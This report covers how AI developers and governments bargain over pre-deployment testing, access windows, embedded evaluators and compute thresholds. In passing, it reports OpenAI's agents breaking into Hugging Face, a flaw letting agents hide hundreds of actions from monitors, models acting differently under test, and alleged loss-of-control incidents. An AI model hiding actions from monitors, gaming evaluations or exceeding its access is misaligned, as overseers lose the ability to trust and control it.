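# Negotiating pre-deployment testing and compute-use commitments between AI developers and governments

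## The parties, the terms on the table and the basic ideas of bargaining

Pre-deployment testing checks an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its release. A compute-use commitment is a company's promise about how it will use its computing power, for example to give notice of a large training run, to pause one, or to reserve a share of its machines for safety work. Governments seek such promises from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the United States and the United Kingdom, government access to unreleased models rests mostly on agreements that a developer may decline, so governments and developers have to negotiate the terms.

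On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to carry out security testing, partly by independent experts, for risks such as biological and cyber attacks, to report flaws publicly, and to help people recognise AI-generated images. AP's *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) noted that nobody had settled who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states that the companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so the parties were already bargaining with future regulation in mind.

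The main federal instrument three years later is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It too is voluntary for developers. Under it, agencies design a framework through which a developer can give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before other outside partners get them.

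### Who bargains

Frontier developers hold the models, employ the people who understand them and choose the release date. They have an obvious reason to worry about delay. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised them to check whether their release plans should allow for the 30 days. It also warned that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. A company may reasonably fear that its first concession will become the minimum for the next request. Developers also have secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that participating companies may face more probing questions about model architecture and training data, and that a federal store of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

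Testing institutes do the technical work. The American one is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the Commerce Department, and the British one is UK AISI, the AI Security Institute. They want access early and deep enough to produce meaningful findings, and they have reason to fear being excluded. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing. By November the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's. OpenAI had by then asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Companies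 rarely lobby on behalf of their own examiners, and one plausible reason OpenAI did so is that passing a weak examiner's tests has little value.

Security agencies care most about what a model can do in a cyber attack and who gets it first. The order makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models it covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check for errors. These agencies are also prospective customers. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs them to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff.

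Elected leaders have to answer both for an AI disaster and for losing an industrial lead. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over worries that the original executive order could hurt American competitiveness, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft.

Legislatures can replace the whole bargain with a statute. California did so in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the state's implementation choices as consequential well beyond California. In Congress, H.R. 6356 would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Legislators also want to know what the executive branch has learned, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped appearing.

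More than one office can act for the government, so a developer that settles terms with one has to ask whether the others will honour them. For example, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to two White House officials, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited to co-manage the center six months earlier.

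### What is on the table

The parties can bargain over which models a promise covers. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples. Eight more companies joined in September, and their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. A company whose models stayed behind the frontier could therefore keep releasing them without triggering the July promise, but each new flagship would trigger the September one, however far behind the frontier it was. The 2026 order instead uses a classified test of cyber capability. The parties could also set a compute threshold, so that the promise applies only to models trained with more than a given amount of compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic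 operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Another term is the access window, the number of days a government has to test a model before the developer releases it further. Its length means little until the parties agree which event ends it. In the 2026 order, that event is release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which may come well before public release. The order's phrase "up to" also sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would comply with the text.

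Governments compete to test new models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. Only one government can be first, so the order of testing is harder to compromise on than a number of days.

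Depth of access is a separate question. A tester who gets the planned public version of a model learns mainly how well its safeguards hold. To learn what the model could do for someone who had broken those safeguards, the tester needs a version without them, which is more dangerous for a company to hand over. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, said in its May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently provide such versions.

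One term to negotiate is who sees the test results. Developers have trade secrets to protect, and publishing a weakness can help attackers exploit it, so the order makes access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. As a result, legislators, rival companies and the public cannot judge whether the testing was any good. The testing rules were secret too. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had still not published it on 10 September.

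Negotiators have left the consequences of a bad test result unspecified more often than any other term. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the 2023 commitments did not explain how test results would inform the decision to release a model, or even whether senior staff had to hear them first. The 2026 order attaches no consequence to a bad result either. Under section 3(c), its testing provisions do not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. A government can therefore secure a long testing window and deep access, find something alarming, and have no agreed right except to discuss it with the developer.

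Unlike the terms above, promises about compute can bind a developer during training, before there is a finished model to examine. The 2026 order contains no compute promises.

The parties can trade these terms against one another. A developer might accept a longer testing window in return for tighter confidentiality, or deeper access if fewer models are covered. A term that looks unacceptable on its own can be acceptable as part of a package.

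### Why governments bargain at all

Even if a government passed a law instead of negotiating, it would still need the unreleased model, preferably with its safeguards off, and engineers willing to explain how the model behaves. A company can comply with a legal duty slowly and literally, and testers with only a few weeks need more cooperation than that. Without a law, the government depends even more on the company's willingness to help. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order's voluntary structure could leave gaps in coverage if major developers don't take part.

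Developers want things in return that governments are well placed to supply. One is expertise. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments with evaluators from across government, which no private firm can easily buy. Another is legitimacy. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, called rigorous testing essential to trust in advanced systems in a statement carried by Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Developers also want government business, and TechTarget questioned whether the 2026 review will be voluntary in practice for vendors who already work with federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. Finally, a developer may hope that a working voluntary scheme will prevent harsher rules.

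The word "voluntary" also needs some care because a developer that turns down a request from a government with the power to restrict its releases cannot assume that its business will go on as before. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. Bargaining theory starts with what each side expects to happen without a deal.

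### The basic terms, in one sale

Suppose Nadia is selling a piano, and a dealer has offered her £900 with free collection. When she negotiates with a private buyer, the dealer's offer is her no-deal alternative, meaning the best she can do if she and the buyer don't agree. Negotiators often call this a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

The private buyer, Tom, wants Nadia to pay for delivery, which costs £100. At a price of £1,000 she would be as well off as if she sold to the dealer, so £1,000 is her reservation point, the worst terms she would accept rather than make no deal. Tom can get a similar piano from a shop for £1,300 plus £100 delivery, so his reservation point is £1,400.

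Any price between £1,000 and £1,400 leaves both of them better off than their alternatives. That range is the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA. Its width, £400, is their combined gain from a deal. The zone alone does not determine how they will divide that gain. At £1,100, for example, Nadia gets £100 of it and Tom gets £300.

Suppose the dealer raises his offer to £1,350. Nadia's reservation point rises to £1,450, which is above Tom's limit, so no price suits them both on the old terms. But Tom has a friend with a van who can move the piano for £30. If Tom takes on the delivery, Nadia needs only £1,350 and Tom can pay up to £1,370, so changing the delivery term as well as the price gives them a £20 zone in which they can agree.

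A red line is a term that a party declares it will not accept, whatever the other side offers in return. Suppose the dealer's figure is again the original £900, and Nadia announces that she will never sell for under £1,200. Her reservation point is still £1,000, because her alternative has not changed. But if she keeps her word, the only possible prices are from £1,200 to £1,400. If she had drawn the line at £1,450, she would have lost a sale that both sides wanted. Anthropic's refusal to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, which Tom's Hardware describes, looks from outside like a red line.

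An opening demand is different again. Nadia may advertise the piano at £1,800 and Tom may begin at £700. A bystander who heard only those two numbers would see a gap of £1,100 and expect the talks to fail, even though there is a £400 zone of prices that both would accept.

For an access window, the developer's reservation point is the longest window it would accept rather than have no deal, and the government's is the shortest it would think worth having. Neither side has a reason to publish its number, so readers of press reports about AI agreements usually don't know it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, gives three figures for the June order: up to 90 days in a rejected draft, 14 days in the version some industry officials pushed for, and 30 days in the signed text. The White House signed at 30, so 90 was not its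 minimum. We can infer much less about the developers' maximum from the 14-day figure. Those officials might have accepted 60 days, or their companies may find even 30 too long and decline to take part, which the order allows.

### Events from July 2023 to December 2026

- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- **12 September 2023:** Eight more join, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the commitments a "bridge to government action".
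- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic enter evaluation partnerships with the US AI Safety Institute.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump rescinds Biden's order.
- **June 2025:** The Trump administration renames the institute CAISI.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
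- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **Early August 2026:** The White House finalises its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports.
- **24 September 2026:** Politico reveals the White House request that US agencies test new models before UK AISI does.
- **29 September 2026:** Leading AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord with Trump.
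- **3 December 2026:** Signatories meet administration officials and agree to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

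## What an agreement on pre-deployment testing contains

By May 2026, five American developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration had announced in July 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. Meta, which also trains large models, was not among them. A change of administration had reopened terms that OpenAI and Anthropic settled less than two years before, and the same could happen to later signatories.

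NIST's announcement summarises the agreements without reproducing them. It says that CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, that the parties will do research together, and that evaluators from other agencies may take part, in classified environments if necessary. It does not specify how long the access window lasts, which models a company must submit, or what happens after a bad result. NIST adds that the drafters left the agreements flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. That probably avoids yearly renegotiation, but it also means the parties must settle many of the practical terms again for each new model.

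CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the date of the announcement, some of them on unreleased models. NIST gives the figure right after a sentence that covers pre-release evaluation, post-release assessment and other research, so the total may include tests of products already on sale. Several tests may also concern the same model, so the number of models tested before launch may be lower than 40. The figure also doesn't measure how often developers changed anything as a result of the tests.

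### What the executive order adds

Executive Order 14409 opened a second route to the models, concerned only with hacking. Three departments are in charge of it: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency). They need only consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits. Section 3 of the White House text has these operative terms:

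- Under 3(a), the agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
- Under 3(b)(i) and (ii), a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The access is subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risk.
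- Under 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government collaborate to select the trusted partners that will have early access.
- Under 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

The 30 days are counted back from the developer's planned launch date, which may change. If the developer launched ten days earlier than planned, testers would lose those ten days unless a separate agreement protected their testing time.

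The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. CAISI's agreements still matter because, according to Tom's Hardware, CAISI also tests for biological and chemical weapons risks. A developer may therefore have two groups of officials examining the same model for different dangers.

Section 5 states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. If an official leaked a company's model details, the company could not sue under the order's confidentiality terms. It would have to rely on a contract or some other law, so developers have good reason to insist on a signed agreement.

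A White House official confirmed that the agencies had finished the detailed framework but didn't describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to World Journal's *白宮閉門會議敲定「AI監督框架」全球關注*, a Chinese-language report relaying Axios. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them on 4 August. Both reports can be true if the companies saw a draft and the agencies completed the final text alone. Semafor also pointed out that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme they hadn't read. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had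 access to it.

### One model, from notice to later testing

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a useful example because the company and the press described it in some detail. In the first week of June, OpenAI said it would comply with the new order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). On 26 June it announced three GPT-5.6 models, the most powerful of which was Sol. The agencies had not yet finished the framework, so the company and officials had to work out terms as they went along.

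The process starts with the developer notifying the government. Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reports that OpenAI told the government about its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. Negotiators have to decide how early a developer gives notice and how much it must disclose. Testers want time to assemble staff and prepare experiments, but early notice means more outsiders know a launch date and a level of capability that rivals and investors would want to know. OpenAI had a particular reason to be careful because it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. In return for notice, officials have to accept limits on whom they tell. Late notice shortens the testing, but very early notice can waste it because the model may change substantially before release. A developer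 also can't tell on its own whether its model exceeds a classified threshold, so it may have to ask earlier than it would like.

The parties then settle which versions of the model the testers will get. OpenAI gave outside assessors of o3, an earlier model, both early checkpoints (copies saved during development) and the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Testers can begin sooner with a checkpoint, though their findings may not hold for the finished model. A launch candidate is very close to the released product, but there may be only days left to act on the findings. Supplying both versions takes engineers' time and shows outsiders something of how the company develops its models.

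If the developer also supplies a version with reduced safeguards, the two sides have to agree where it will run, who can use it and when access will end. Without that version, testers can check some of the developer's claims much better than others. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated attacks to find jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safeguards. Testers could check the strength of those safeguards on the public version. OpenAI also reported that Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested. That claim is much harder to check on the public version, which may refuse to try.

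Some tests draw on government secrets, such as how a particular weapon works or where a military network is weak. CAISI can run these tests in classified environments, with experts from several agencies giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Most of the developer's staff cannot enter these environments, and the company may receive a conclusion without the evidence behind it. It may also be unable to tell if the testers set the model up wrongly. The government takes a risk too, because it exposes secrets to a commercial product and perhaps to the engineers who support it.

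Feedback is a large part of what a developer gains from the agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for using outside testers. A developer will want each failure described precisely enough to reproduce it, but testers have a reason to keep their exact questions private. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the renamed center, notes that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. This means they learn to do well on those particular questions, and the score stops measuring the wider ability.

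One compromise is for testers to report patterns in a model's answers. Scale's test has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and the models it tried usually answered even when they had recognised a question as risky. A developer can work on that problem without seeing the questions. But the feedback is only useful if developers receive it unchanged, and critics of the center's new reporting line to the White House worry that officials could alter or mute its findings, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

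The government got more from OpenAI at the release stage than the order provides for. It asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of customers, whom the administration would approve case by case, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had raised concerns. The delay was meant to let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the models. Kundu found it unclear how customers could qualify. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

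OpenAI agreed anyway. It called the limited release a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability within weeks, and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. It also said that this degree of government access should not become permanent. Giving up some control over one launch looks like a reasonable trade for the hope of some influence over the rules for later ones, but OpenAI was not choosing freely. Earlier the same month, the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, so OpenAI had seen what could happen in a dispute. *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* (Washenko, 2026) also rejects the idea that the review was voluntary.

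Testing can continue after release, and CAISI's agreements provide for it. Later testing is useful because users discover new jailbreaks and developers change their safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark results can't cover every way people might use GPT-5.6 or combine it with other tools. The parties need to agree whether the developer will keep supplying a version with reduced safeguards, and how quickly it will respond to new findings. After release, the government has lost one source of leverage because it can no longer delay the launch. The developer can still repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

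### When a second government wants the same model

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, and OpenAI named the American and British institutes together when it described its outside testing to the Future of Life Institute. The British institute has much more funding, so a developer that wanted thorough testing might well prefer it. But most of the developers it wants to test are American companies, which have more to fear from the US government than from the British one.

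The White House had that advantage when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to hold new models back from UK AISI. Accounts differ on how long the companies were asked to wait. In Politico's version, described earlier, they were to wait until US agencies had tested a model. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story relaying the Telegraph, describes a request not to share models with the institute before release. Under the first version, Britain could still examine a model before the public got it, though with less time, while under the second it would lose pre-deployment testing altogether.

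In either case, one government was limiting what a developer could offer another. The request went to the companies, so Britain could lose access without taking part in the discussion. The executive order could have a similar effect without a special request. If a foreign testing institute counts as one of the order's "other trusted partners", a developer following the order would have to withhold the model from that institute until the American window closed. Conner lists sharing with foreign governments among the questions that the unpublished framework leaves open.

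On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed itself and that American developers could give Britain early access to their models without getting into trouble. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the story rested on the Telegraph's account alone. The reported change gives Britain no right to any model, so it still has to persuade each developer, and the developers now know that Washington may object.

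Two institutes can test copies of the same model at the same time, so governments could avoid much of this conflict by agreeing to start together. That would put more strain on the developer's support staff. The United States would also lose its chance to learn about a dangerous capability before anyone else, which may be why it wanted to go first.

### Evaluators inside the company

An access window just before release comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model may do serious harm while its developer uses it internally, often long before launch. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't judge from the model alone. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their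 developers, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But a recent incident supports it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Apollo points out that the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

An embedded evaluator works within the developer for weeks or months, with access to some of its staff and internal systems. In September Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). At the end of that month Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings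 had little influence on a company's decisions.

OpenAI had already tried a small version from 21 July to 11 August, when two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They were accompanied on site and used company devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

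This shows what deep access can produce, since a tester with only the model could hardly have found flaws in the company's monitoring. However, the known result was a set of repairs, and CNA reports no change to any model's release. The government did change the launch of GPT-5.6, but press accounts attribute this to officials' concerns rather than to a published evaluation.

The terms of publication also limited what the public could learn from the pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose those redactions independently, so readers could not tell how much was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

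On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will carry out separate assessments of alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is a form of training by trial and reward.
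- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish what it finds.

Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo also obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Outsiders need this explanation because they can only judge a finding if they know what the evaluators were unable to examine.

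This falls short of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Those are fair points about a pilot, but employees can talk to their colleagues without asking first. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that the programme still does not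 meet Altman's pledge.

He also writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this. No law required it, but California had sued the company in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and ITPro attributes the programme to political pressure. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that such commitments can shape what people later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

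CNA reports that, besides hiring external auditors, each signatory will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Because the companies will hire their own auditors, the audit contracts will largely determine what the auditors can see and publish.

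## Compute thresholds and promises about the use of compute

Testers can examine a model only after its developer has at least partly trained it, so governments that want to be involved earlier have mostly bargained over training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why compute suits this purpose. A developer can estimate it before training from the planned design and the amount of data, which it has to do anyway to budget for chips, and can calculate it again afterward. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check roughly how much compute its customer used without seeing the design or the data. Training compute is also a single number, so parties who disagree about how dangerous a model will be can still agree on whether it crossed a threshold.

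### Counting the operations

A dense model uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text. For such a model the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 has two parts. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

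Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens and reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above a threshold of 10²⁵ and below one of 10²⁶. A developer training a similar model, with 400 billion parameters, would need about 42 trillion tokens to cross the higher threshold.

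The other way to count operations is from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that speed, the example model would need about 19,000 chips for ten weeks. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, so the developer would need more chips or more time. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the training dates could use this method to check whether the developer's figure was plausible.

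The parties also have to agree on which training counts. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first large run, because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute and other companies often did it. That was reasonable in 2024, but reinforcement learning has since become a large undertaking, and California counts it. If the developer of the example model used another 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10²⁶ under California's rule but stay at 3.6 × 10²⁵ under Heim and Koessler's.

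### What each threshold triggers

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Companies training models above this threshold, or intending to, had to tell the federal government about their current and planned training, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a small specialised model might still help someone design a pathogen. Owners also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

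The order's main compute threshold placed little burden on developers at first. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, noted that no existing model had reached it. But training compute was growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler, or tenfold in about 20 months. A developer deciding whether to accept a threshold should therefore consider its planned training runs more than its existing models. In this case the growth mattered little, because Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

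The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The EU code of practice offers one way to meet these duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. *Recital 112* of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bases the early deadline on the fact that developers allocate compute in advance.

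With its notice, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments unconvincing, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, and the provider then has to wait six months before asking it to reconsider. So the threshold mainly determines who has to make the case about the extra duties, the provider for models above it or the Commission for models below it.

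California and New York both set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Companies that cross it are mostly required to publish documents and report incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties.

| Instrument | Compute line | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for mainly biological data) | Notice of training, security details, safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
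| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice within two weeks; evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force; providers can contest the presumption |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A public report at release and incident reports; larger companies also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours; larger companies must also register | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

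The developer of the example model would have to notify the European Commission but would have no obligations to California or New York under these laws. Neither state would have the right to test even a much larger model before release.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's compute threshold hardly changed between SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, but the duties attached to it changed a great deal.

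SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as an attack with mass casualties. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, the bill would also have required an independent audit every year.

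The bill's $100 million cost test would have exempted some training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, using what they call a rather optimistic rental rate. At that price, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations before the bill applied. They also cite evidence that the computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so a fixed $100 million threshold would have exempted larger and larger runs. Smaller companies would welcome that, but a government worried about what a model can do has less reason to care how much its training cost.

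Anthropic asked legislators to drop the bill's proposed state agency for frontier models and its penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. Legislators largely met both requests in August 2024, and Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to SB 1047 in a letter to Newsom, writing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. His veto message called for practices "rooted in science and fact". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both and reply that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get, because companies choose what they disclose about their own systems. This is a good argument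 for disclosure rules but a weaker one for SB 1047's ban on risky releases, which needed someone to judge the evidence as well as collect it.

Newsom also objected that the bill's threshold covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The next bill, SB 53, still used a threshold of 10²⁶. It reserved its heavier duties for companies with high revenue, so a start-up with billions from investors and few sales would escape them. The two sides never found a better proxy for danger, and reached a deal by requiring less of the companies above the threshold.

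According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an expert report that Newsom had commissioned strongly emphasised transparency, and Wiener amended SB 53 to match. A California Assembly committee analysis lists three advocacy groups (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) as the bill's sponsors and Anthropic among its supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

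The testing duty shrank the most. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. On its face, the text would let a company report that none were involved, though a false report would be illegal. Under the law, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can voluntarily give CAISI an unreleased model to test without first publishing a report on it.

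SB 53 also allows for its compute threshold to change. Every year from 2027, a state department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether others could verify the answer. Compute does well on both criteria, so another measure would have to track risk much better to replace it.

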